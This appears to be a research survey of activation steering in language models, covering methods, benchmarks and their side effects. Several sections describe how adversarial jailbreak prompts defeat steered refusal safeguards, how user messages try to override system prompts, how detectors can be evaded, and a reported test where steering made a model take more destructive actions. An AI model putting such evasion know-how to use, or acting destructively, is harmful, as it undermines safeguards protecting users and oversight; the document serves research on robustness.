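- DoLa compares the next-token probabilities in the final layer with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It reads the model's internal activations but changes only the final probabilities.
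- Function vectors do change the activations. Researchers run the model on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, average the outputs of selected attention heads, and add the sum of these averages to the residual stream.
- Task vectors also change the activations. They replace the residual stream at one layer with a vector recorded from a prompt with worked examples.

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it raised the original LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models tested, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%.

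Function and task vectors are meant to make a model perform a task without examples in its prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words. The table shows how often steering reached a given share of the accuracy the same model had with five examples in its prompt.

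| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the settings from the original research, function vectors came within 10% of the target in only a fifth of cases. Tuning the settings for each model and task raised this to about half. That figure is optimistic because the researchers took the best result from a large search.

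The number of heads needed also differs between models. In the original research on function vectors, about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. In a version of Mistral 7B, function vectors for naming capitals had little effect until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, which is half of the model's heads. A developer therefore can't assume that choosing a few heads will work in one model because it worked in another.

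Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and heads, type of attention, vocabulary and other design features, but found no clear pattern that explained the failures. However, task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the tested models that had at least 13 billion weights.

These findings are consistent with those of Tan and colleagues. A correlation between rankings means that the same behaviours are relatively easy to steer in both models, but one model may still respond far less. The methods and goals also differed, and function vectors for naming capitals are only indirect evidence about vectors for honesty or refusal. The truthfulness experiments described earlier are more direct evidence. In those, Inference-Time Intervention helped some models and made others less accurate.

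Both groups built new vectors for every model, so their results show how well a method transfers, but not whether a finished vector still works after a model update. A vector usually can't be used in a model of a different size because it has the wrong number of entries. It still fits the same model after further training, but may no longer have the same effect. Training can change how a model responds to steering. Function vectors worked better on average in models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, while task vectors worked worse. The steering against social bias described earlier worked as intended in pretrained models but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The safest course is to rebuild and retest the vector after each update.

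### Adversarial prompts

Most tests of steering under distribution shift ask whether the intended effect survives. Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé asked instead, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, whether everything else stays intact. They divide specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target, into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
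- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those related behaviours under distribution shift, including adversarial prompts.

Their main test case was over-refusal. They aimed to make models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while still refusing requests that really are harmful.

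They compared five methods on four models with two to eight billion weights. The first two use the difference in means and the probe direction, and the next two train a vector to make good answers more likely. The last, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to protect true refusals. It computes one direction for false refusals and another for true ones, removes some of the overlap from the first, and ablates what remains.

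The researchers built each vector from 256 examples, which included refusals of harmful requests. They chose the steering strength that best separated answers to harmless requests from answers to harmful ones. Another model then judged the harm in answers to plain harmful requests and to 100 harmful requests combined with each of 25 adversarial prompts. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the unsteered scores in the first row and the changes from them in the others.

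| Method | Answers harmless requests | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Probe direction | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Trained vector | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| Trained vector with probe | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

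With the difference in means, the model answered more harmless requests, and its safety score on plain harmful requests fell by only 0.04. But on adversarial prompts meant to jailbreak the model, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. A developer who ran only the ordinary safety test would have missed this drop and approved the intervention.

Partial orthogonalisation raised the share of requests that the model answered from 43% to 100% on a harder set of harmless requests, but safety under adversarial prompts still fell by 0.25. With the difference in means, safety fell by 0.28 whether or not the training examples included refusals of harmful requests.

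The other models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Safety under adversarial prompts fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. In general, the methods that reduced over-refusal the most also lost the most safety.

Models mostly kept their general abilities. The clearest exception was the trained vector on Qwen2.5 7B, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The other losses were not statistically significant, but each test had only 500 questions, so a loss of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

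The audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, described earlier, independently supports the main result, since steering for other traits also affected harmful answers much more when the prompt contained a jailbreak.

### Why ordinary safety tests miss the damage

Goyal and Daumé compared activations to learn why robustness fell, and found that adversarial prompts moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also acts on disguised harmful ones.

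This can happen while plain requests stay safe. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto a refusal direction is above zero, and steering lowers that projection by 2.

| Request | Before steering | After steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 5 | 3 | Still refuses |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 1 | −1 | Now answers, as intended |
| Disguised harmful | 1 | −1 | Now answers |

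The plain request starts far enough above the threshold to stay above it after the change. The other two start at the same point, so no intervention strength can make the model answer one and refuse the other. Real activations are more complicated, and the researchers' plots show only the two directions along which the activations vary most, so other directions might still separate the disguised requests from the harmless ones.

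The same problem occurs outside refusals. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to trust a text supplied by the user when it contradicted what they had learned in training. With the difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B gave the text's answer 52% of the time, up from 35%, and it answered questions without any text about as well as before. However, when the text was related to the question but did not answer it, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. For example, the question might ask who won a basketball championship in 1994 while the text named the 1996 winner. The steering had apparently made the model rely more on any text, whether or not it was relevant.

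Developers could include adversarial prompts when they choose the vector and its strength. Goyal and Daumé think this may help, but warn that it might not protect against new kinds of attack.

### Would fine-tuning have the same weakness?

Goyal and Daumé did not fine-tune the models to reduce over-refusal, so we can't tell from their results whether steering is worse than fine-tuning in this respect. Fine-tuning may have the same problem, because if disguised harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, training it to answer more of the harmless ones could make it answer the disguised ones too. Two of the five steering methods learn from example answers, much as fine-tuning does, and they still lost 0.19 and 0.23 on Llama 3.1 8B.

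Fine-tuning, however, can change how a model computes its activations. It could in principle teach the model to tell the two kinds of request apart, which adding a constant vector cannot do.

Steering can be more robust than fine-tuning when the aim is to make a model safer rather than more willing to answer. Tan and colleagues report that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that steering withstood adversarial attacks that broke safeguards based on prompts and fine-tuning. Steering towards the Assistant Axis also made models harder to jailbreak. The weakness that Goyal and Daumé found may therefore come as much from the goal of reducing refusals as from steering itself, since any attempt to make a model refuse less risks loosening a safeguard. To separate the two explanations, researchers could steer one copy of a model and fine-tune another until both answer the same share of harmless requests,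 then test both copies with the same adversarial prompts.

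## Can narrower or conditional interventions avoid the damage?

Narrower interventions can avoid part of the damage. In tests on small open models, steering only when a fault appears, or changing only some of the numbers in an activation, removed more toxic text within the same limits on lost capability. Rotating activations instead of adding to them also preserved benchmark scores better. But most of these tests checked only a few abilities. Making two directions perpendicular also often fails to separate the behaviours, and conditional steering adds a new source of failure because its detector can be wrong.

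### Steering only the tokens that need it

Adding a constant vector changes the model's activations by the same amount whether it is writing a recipe or an insult. Activation capping avoids some of this by acting only below a threshold. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more general method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. The method uses three sets of sentences: source examples of the unwanted behaviour, target examples of the desired behaviour, and control examples that steering should not affect. For toxicity, 32 sentences in each set were enough.

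1. Compute a steering vector from the source and target examples with any existing method.
2. At each layer, average each sentence's activations over its tokens, and train a probe to tell source sentences from control sentences.
3. During generation, apply the probe to the current token's activation h. It returns a number g between 0 and 1, which is high if the activation resembles the source examples.
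4. Mix the original activation with the steered one in that proportion:

h' = (1 − g)h + g × (steered h)

If steering adds αv, scaling that term by g gives h' = h + gαv. With α = 2, a harmless token with g = 0.05 is steered with strength 0.1, and a toxic one with g = 0.9 is steered with strength 1.8.

The table shows the toxicity of the models' answers in percent. For each entry, the researchers used the intervention strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

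| Model | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | The same, scaled by token | Inference-Time Intervention | The same, scaled by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

Scaling beat constant steering, the right simple baseline, in all six comparisons. With contrastive activation addition, it also beat three earlier conditional methods on every model. The test prompts came from a different dataset than the training sentences, so the gain carried over to new inputs. However, the researchers chose each strength using the same results they reported, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Both capability measures also served as limits, so they provide little evidence about abilities that nobody chose to protect.

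In one of the paper's examples, scaling confined the damage to the relevant prompt but did not remove it. The model was steered away from bananas and given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man. With constant contrastive activation addition, it switched to writing about computer code. With scaling, it continued the story, even at twice the overall strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the scaled version avoided the fruit by rambling about text files. Inference-Time Intervention with scaling did better, replacing the monkey's bananas with cheese.

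### Changing only some of the numbers

The method above still adds the whole vector when the probe detects toxicity. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also restricts which of the activation's numbers change, using two gates that each allow or block a change to each number.

The first gate is fixed in advance and excludes numbers that carry little information about the behaviour. For each number, the researchers estimate the chance that it is higher on a random toxic example than on a random harmless one. A number with a chance of 0.5 is useless for telling the two apart. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps only numbers with a chance below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

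The second gate works at every token. It fits one bell curve to a number's values on toxic examples and another to its values on harmless ones, then allows steering only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. The full update is

h' = h + αg × m₁ × m₂ × v

where g is the token's gate from a conditional method, and m₁ and m₂ are lists of zeros and ones from the two new gates. The lists multiply v number by number.

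Suppose an activation has three numbers, (1.7, 0.4, 1.5), and αg is 1. The third number differs too little between toxic and harmless text to pass the first gate. The first two average 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with equal spread, so the second gate opens above 1. If v is (−2, −2, −0.2), ordinary steering gives (−0.3, −1.6, 1.3). This pushes the second number far below its harmless average, although it was already in the right range. With both gates, only the first number changes, which gives (−0.3, 0.4, 1.5).

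Under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, token-level scaling alone cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52% on Gemma 3 4B, and adding the two gates cut it to 0.48%. On Qwen3 1.7B, the figures were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%. The gates improved on the conditional method alone in all eight combinations of model, method and task. The second gate accounted for most of this improvement, and it beat a simpler gate that steered any number within its usual toxic range.

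The gains were smaller when the goal was to stop the model mentioning a concept such as churches or balloons. On Qwen3, adding the gates to token-level scaling cut mentions from 66% to 59% of their original rate. Fereidouni and colleagues again chose each strength using the results they reported, and protected only perplexity and MMLU. Changing fewer numbers doesn't always do less damage, as Li and colleagues found when they steered individual numbers instead of whole heads.

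### Finding the least disruptive change

Another approach is to measure the disturbance and minimise it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction d, then look for the least harmful activation that meets this requirement. They first scale the activation h and the direction d to length one. The steered activation x must also have length one, and x·d must equal a chosen value. Among all such x, the method minimises

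damage = average of ((x − h)·a)²

over a large sample of ordinary activations a. A change therefore costs more if it lies along directions that the model often uses.

An example needs three dimensions, because in two dimensions there are at most two activations to choose from. Let h = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d be the third axis, with a required alignment of 0.6. Suppose changes along the first axis carry nine times the penalty of changes along the others.

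- Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). The damage is 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.6² = 0.52.
- The best choice is about (0.57, 0.56, 0.6). The damage is 9 × 0.03² + 0.24² + 0.6² = 0.43.

The second activation is slightly further from h, but it almost avoids the expensive axis.

On Qwen2.5 14B, this measure of damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the data points came from varying the steering strength, and any measure that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy.

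Compared with adding a vector, the method preserved up to 20% more accuracy for the same effect on behaviour. But most of this advantage seems to come from rotation. On all four models tested, a plain rotation towards d came within about a third of a percentage point of the method's average accuracy and within about two points of its success rate. These figures are averages over all strengths, so the gap could be larger at some of them. Still, a developer could probably get most of the benefit from plain rotation.

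### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length, while rotation preserves it. *Angular Steering* (2025) proposed rotating activations within a plane that contains the target direction, on the grounds that this leaves every direction perpendicular to the plane unaffected. If p and q are the activation's coordinates in the plane, rotation by an angle θ gives

(p cos θ − q sin θ, p sin θ + q cos θ)

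Rotating (3, 4) by about 16 degrees towards the first axis gives (4, 3), and both have length 5. Adding 1 to the first number instead gives (4, 4), which has length 5.7. But the rotation also lowers the second number from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it unchanged. Rotation can therefore have side effects on anything the model represents along the plane's second axis.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) applies this formula only at layers where the average activations for two contrasting groups of prompts have projections of opposite sign on the target direction. Dang and Ngo argue that *Angular Steering* makes small models incoherent because its implementation fails to preserve length. But the formula they give for *Angular Steering* does preserve length, since it replaces the part of the activation in the plane with another vector of equal length in the same plane. The two methods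 differ because *Angular Steering* turns every activation to the same angle, whereas *Selective Steering* turns every activation by the same amount. Turning both (3, 4) and (4, −3) to the first axis gives (5, 0), which erases the difference between them. This loss may explain some of the incoherence.

Selective rotation preserved capability well. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.8% without steering, 68.0% with selective rotation and 50.0% with addition. On Qwen2.5 3B, rotation kept accuracy at 68.4%, while addition reduced it almost to zero. The researchers chose the rotation angle only for its effect on the target behaviour, so these benchmarks are a fair test of abilities the method was not tuned to preserve.

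The addition baseline was weak, though, because it used a single strength, and a lower one might have done much less harm. Ordinary ablation kept accuracy at 67.6% and 66.2% on the two models but had less effect on the target behaviour. Each benchmark had only 100 questions. The target behaviour was also refusing less, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, so neither paper shows that rotation makes models safer.

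### Protecting one direction from another

If a developer knows which property to protect, the obvious remedy is to remove it from the steering vector. For a steering direction v and a protected direction p, both of length one, the new vector is

v⊥ = v − (v·p)p

In the earlier example, h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and politeness lies along p = (1, 0). The dot product v·p is 0.6, so v⊥ = (0, 0.8). Steering along v⊥ with α = 2 gives (3, 2.6), and politeness stays at 3 instead of rising to 4.2.

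The protection also weakens the steering. The projection onto v rises from 2.6 to 3.88, a gain of 1.28, where ordinary steering would have gained 2. In general, the vector keeps a fraction 1 − (v·p)² of its effect along v. That is 64% here, but it would be only 19% if the cosine similarity between v and p were 0.9.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two behaviours that developers want to separate, giving in to pressure and accepting evidence. A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, but correct a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. The directions for the two behaviours typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, the same as in the example. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 26 to 35 of their 50 most involved attention heads.

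A setting counted as selective if the model gave in to pressure no more often and accepted evidence more often, whether or not the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, making the directions perpendicular raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The number rose from 0 to 3 on Llama 3.2 but fell from 2 to 1 on Llama 3.1, and the best setting on Gemma 3 used the original directions.

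*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* used a related transformation when steering Llama 2 7B Chat to be less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. Sycophancy fell from 85.0 to 51.5 with or without the transformation. Warmth fell from 61.5 to 30.0 with ordinary vectors and to 42.0 with transformed ones. The transformation recovered over a third of the lost warmth, but the model was still less warm than before steering.

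### Why interference can survive

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* They computed directions for five personality traits and made them perpendicular to one another. An AI judge then scored the steered answers on every trait from 1 to 5. The table shows the absolute difference in Llama 3 8B's scores between steering up and steering down.

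| Trait steered | Change in that trait, original directions | Change in that trait, perpendicular directions | Largest change in another trait, original directions | Largest change in another trait, perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
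| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

On average, the largest side effect shrank only from 3.08 to 2.86 points and remained almost as large as the intended effect. A Mistral model showed a similar pattern. The table omits smaller side effects, which may have shrunk more. Fluency also seemed to fall, from 5.0 to about 4.4, when the researchers increased openness, though the 5.0 comes from an earlier paper.

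Interference persists partly because the directions are perpendicular only at the layer where researchers adjust them, and later layers can mix them again. Suppose a later layer adds half of the second number to the first. Without steering, (3, 1) becomes (3.5, 1). With steering that raises only the second number, (3, 2.6) becomes (4.3, 2.6), so politeness ends up 0.8 higher than it would have been without steering. Moving the intervention to another layer may not help. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two steering vectors could be almost perpendicular at one layer and point in strongly opposing directions at another, and concluded that the choice of layer only determines which interference occurs.

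The behaviours may also be linked in the text itself. An answer that sounds more open and sociable may also sound less anxious to both the judge and a human reader, and no choice of directions can change that. This would fit Yap's finding that the vectors mainly affected a single axis of behaviour, even though no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

Removing a protected direction is worth trying, but the protected behaviour still needs to be tested separately. For example, Goyal and Daumé's partial orthogonalisation kept most refusals of plain harmful requests but not of disguised ones.

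### When the detector is wrong

Constant steering acts on every input. A conditional method acts only when it detects a likely fault, but it can miss a faulty answer or interfere with a good one. If faults are rare, needless interventions can greatly outnumber useful ones.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 answers would be toxic, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also reacts to 2% of harmless answers. Out of 100,000 answers:

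| | Detector acts | Detector does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of 2,093 interventions, or 4.5%, are useful. Conditional steering still alters far fewer harmless answers than constant steering, which would alter all 99,900. But developers often use conditional steering because it lets them raise the strength, so each false alarm can damage an answer more than constant steering at a lower strength would.

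Checking every token creates more chances for error. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per token and false alarms are independent, a harmless answer of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). False alarms probably cluster on certain words or topics, so fewer answers would contain any, but those answers would contain several. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reduce the harm from false alarms by using the probe's output to set the steering strength, so a weak false alarm causes only weak steering. However, they train the probe on averages over whole sentences and then apply it to single tokens, which may look quite different.

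Both methods also rely on a mix of toxic and harmless text that real use is unlikely to match. The probe is trained on equal numbers of toxic and control sentences, and Fereidouni and colleagues assume that toxic and harmless text are equally likely. They suggest lowering the assumed share of toxic text when most inputs are harmless. In the example with averages of 2 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an assumed share of 1 in 1,000 would raise the gate's threshold from 1 to about 4.5. Fewer than 1% of toxic activations would exceed that threshold, so the gate would almost never open. A single number doesn't provide enough evidence to identify a rare fault, so the token-level gate has to exclude most harmless text first.

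False alarms have already done damage, as when the honesty threshold described earlier also caught neutral text. Users can also cause misses deliberately, with adversarial prompts that make harmful requests resemble harmless ones in the model's activations. A detector that reads those activations may therefore fail on the requests it most needs to catch. To estimate both kinds of error before release, developers need to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic and misses on adversarial prompts, because a balanced test set of plain examples represents neither.

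## When are they a better choice than prompting or fine-tuning?

For most purposes, prompting is the better first choice. On AxBench, the main benchmark comparing these approaches, a simple instruction beat the standard steering methods by a wide margin. Some newer steering methods match or beat prompting, but they need training and still cause more side effects than prompting does. Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to talk a model out of its instructions.

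### What AxBench tested

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make Gemma 2 2B and 9B include a given concept in their answers. For each model and layer, it used 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Methods that learn from data had 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained it.

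The model then answered ordinary requests that had nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and one that never mentions it gets 0. A method therefore can't score well by ignoring the concept or by repeating it endlessly.

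The table shows the results for concepts from layer 20. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It trains two small matrices alongside each large one without changing the original weights.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
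| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The difference in means scored less than a third as high as prompting. The autoencoder result is more surprising, because the concepts were the labels of the autoencoder's own features. However, LoReFT scored slightly higher than prompting (0.701 versus 0.698) for concepts from layer 10 of the smaller model.

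### Why the test is narrow

AxBench measures whether a method can make a model include an unrelated subject in its answer without making the answer worse. This is a fair test of the trade-off between control and quality, but only a partial guide to a method's effect on truthfulness or safety.

Prompting has an advantage on AxBench because the models had already learned to follow instructions, and an instruction to mention apple trees is easy to follow. An instruction to be truthful is harder because it doesn't help the model recognise a misconception, though few-shot prompting still beat truthfulness steering on LLaMA-7B, as described earlier. Developers also usually want to suppress a fault, whereas AxBench tests whether a method can add something. None of its requests are attempts to undo the developer's instruction, as a jailbreak would be.

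### Did later methods close the gap?

Two groups replied in defense of sparse autoencoders. The features that Arad and colleagues kept after applying the filter described earlier beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 of the 9B model but not at layer 20. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for features that matched the tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study.

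Prompting still did better, and it also improved with these simpler labels. Like the filter, the Stack Exchange method keeps only concepts that have a good feature, but a developer who starts with a behaviour may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and say it is better suited to research than to production.

Other researchers trained better vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers with and without the concept. They trained the vector so that adding it would make the answer with the concept more likely, and ablating its direction would make the ordinary answer more likely. *HyperSteer* (2025) uses a separate network that takes a description of the concept as input and produces a vector for each prompt.

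Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by studying what a prompt does to activations. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt shifted some tokens strongly and barely touched others, while ordinary steering shifts them all equally. They therefore trained a replacement that sets the strength for each token:

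h' = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are trained to predict how much the prompt would have shifted that token. The method adds nothing if h·w + b is −0.3, but adds 1.6z if it is 0.8 and α is 2. The strongest version does this at every layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector trained on pairs | 0.606 | 0.892 |
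| *HyperSteer* | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompt replacement, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The prompt replacement scored higher because it expressed the concept more clearly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. It also did well on behaviours more relevant to safety. Heyman and Vandeputte made three models evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. On Qwen2.5 7B, the trait score was 71.6 with a prompt, 83.9 with the replacement and 34.8 with the difference in means. On the two Llama models, the replacement led by only about one point. These tests strengthened bad traits, so they don't show that the method would suppress them equally well.

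Prompting may have the advantage on larger models. On Gemma 3 27B, a prompt scored 1.547 and the vector trained by Wu, Yu and colleagues scored 1.269. Fine-tuning with their version of LoRA scored 0.982, lower than the single vector's score. But fine-tuning scores depend heavily on the training settings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, far above the 0.641 in the original table and also above prompting.

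The case for prompting is strongest when more side effects are counted. In their comparison of 23 methods, Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of damage with equal weight. On both Gemma models, every steering method that had a stronger effect than their main prompting method also did more damage. The prompt replacement was one of the methods that expressed the concept more strongly but did more damage. Steering has therefore caught up with prompting on AxBench's own score, but not on the broader balance between effect and damage that a developer cares about.

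Interventions also work together with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested how well Gemma 2 9B followed instructions about answer format. A prompt alone produced the right format 85.7% of the time, and adding a single-layer replacement raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On a Mistral model, the combination raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

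### Data and running costs

A prompt needs no training examples, and the difference in means needs few. Yang and colleagues found that it keeps a relatively large share of its effect with only a handful. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the prompt replacement need more to approach their full effect, so the steering methods that compete with prompting lose part of steering's original appeal. Single neurons may be an exception. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that the vectors individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream steer open models about as well as trained methods do, without any training data.

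The computation needed at inference rarely determines which method is the better choice. Adding a vector to the residual stream of Llama 2 7B takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model does billions of multiplications. More elaborate methods also seem to add little overhead. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes of preparation and no extra memory during use. *FineSteer* (2026) took 40.43 milliseconds per token and another steering method took 40.38, though this comparison leaves out the unsteered model.

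A prompt takes up space in the context and adds tokens to process. LoRA adds no computation during inference once a developer merges it into the weights, but merging is impractical for a company that serves many customers with different adapters, since swapping them during use adds computation.

Access is often the deciding factor, since most customers of closed models can only send text.

Prompting also transferred better to other languages than LoRA or difference-in-means steering. Yang and colleagues set up each method with English data and tested it on Gemma 2 2B in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the AxBench score, while LoRA kept 92% and difference-in-means steering kept 46%. Steering inserted the concept about as often as in English, but the answers became much less relevant and fluent.

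### Users who push back

A user can try to override a system prompt with a message, since both are text. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a steering vector, which isn't part of the conversation, is harder to override. They took 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts and wrote user messages that told the model to disobey them. They enforced the rules with either a prompt or a vector that suppressed the forbidden behaviour. Scores combine obedience to the rule, fluency and relevance, with a maximum of 2.

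| Defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vector scored at least twice as high as either prompt. Prompts protected the larger model less well, which Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute to its greater tendency to follow the user's instructions. Without an attack, however, prompting was better at suppression too. In a separate test on 100 ordinary concepts, prompting scored 1.258 on the 27B model and the vector scored 1.031.

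The test also favoured steering, because the attack targeted written instructions. An attacker who knew about the vector might look for inputs on which it fails, and the results on disguised harmful requests suggest that such inputs exist. Steering is therefore a good defence against users who argue with the system prompt, but it is much less certain to withstand attacks designed to defeat it.

The same study offers some evidence about long conversations, from a test that filled Gemma 3 12B's context with more and more examples of the model breaking the rule. The vector held up much better than a prompt at the start of the context, and about as well as one placed after the user's message, though that placement tended to leak the system prompt. The test differs from a real conversation over many turns, where the developer could also repeat the instruction or counter drift with a short inserted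 exchange, as in *ContextEcho*.

### Adjusting, reversing and rebuilding

Steering offers finer control than prompting. A developer can raise the steering strength α from 1 to 1.2, but a prompt asking for 20% more caution won't reliably produce it. Ostermann and colleagues consider local, reversible control steering's distinctive advantage. But the advantage over fine-tuning is limited, because a LoRA adapter kept separate from the weights also has an adjustable strength and can be removed to restore the original model.

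After a model update, developers should rebuild a vector or an adapter, but they only need to retest a prompt. Recomputing a difference-in-means vector takes minutes. Most of the work is choosing a new layer and strength and checking for side effects. Skipping these checks is risky, given the differences Da Silva and colleagues found between models.

### Do developers use steering in their products?

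The clearest public sign of steering in a product is a safeguard that Anthropic soon withdrew. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described measures against using Fable to develop frontier language models. The card explained that recent models can accelerate their own development (quoted in Willison, 2026). When a classifier detected such work, the system would quietly make Fable less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", according to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*.

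After heavy criticism, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests then went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user could see the switch. Anthropic confirmed in its 11 June changelog that it had changed how the safeguards behave.

It is unclear from the card which of the three methods Anthropic applied, so the card doesn't prove that a steering vector ever ran in the product. The purpose was also unusual, because Anthropic intended to reduce capability, which is normally the main drawback of steering. The episode is therefore not a confirmed case of a developer leaving steering on to make a product more truthful or less harmful, and it doesn't show what OpenAI or Google do.

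Users would struggle to detect such an intervention themselves. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens during inference as seriously as their published specifications for model behavior.

Use in testing is better documented. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions and found that positive emotions increased destructive actions while negative ones reduced them. Such steering helps developers understand a model before release, but they would have little reason to leave it on for customers. The work on activation capping and single neurons was also research, done on open models.

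### Choosing between them

A prompt is the right choice when the model can follow the instruction and users have little reason to try to get around it. It is also usually the only choice for customers of a closed model, and the safest one for a developer who lacks the resources to test for side effects.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when the change is permanent, there are enough good examples, and the model has to learn something that a constant vector can't supply. It also suits developers who want one model for everyone and don't need to adjust the behaviour later.

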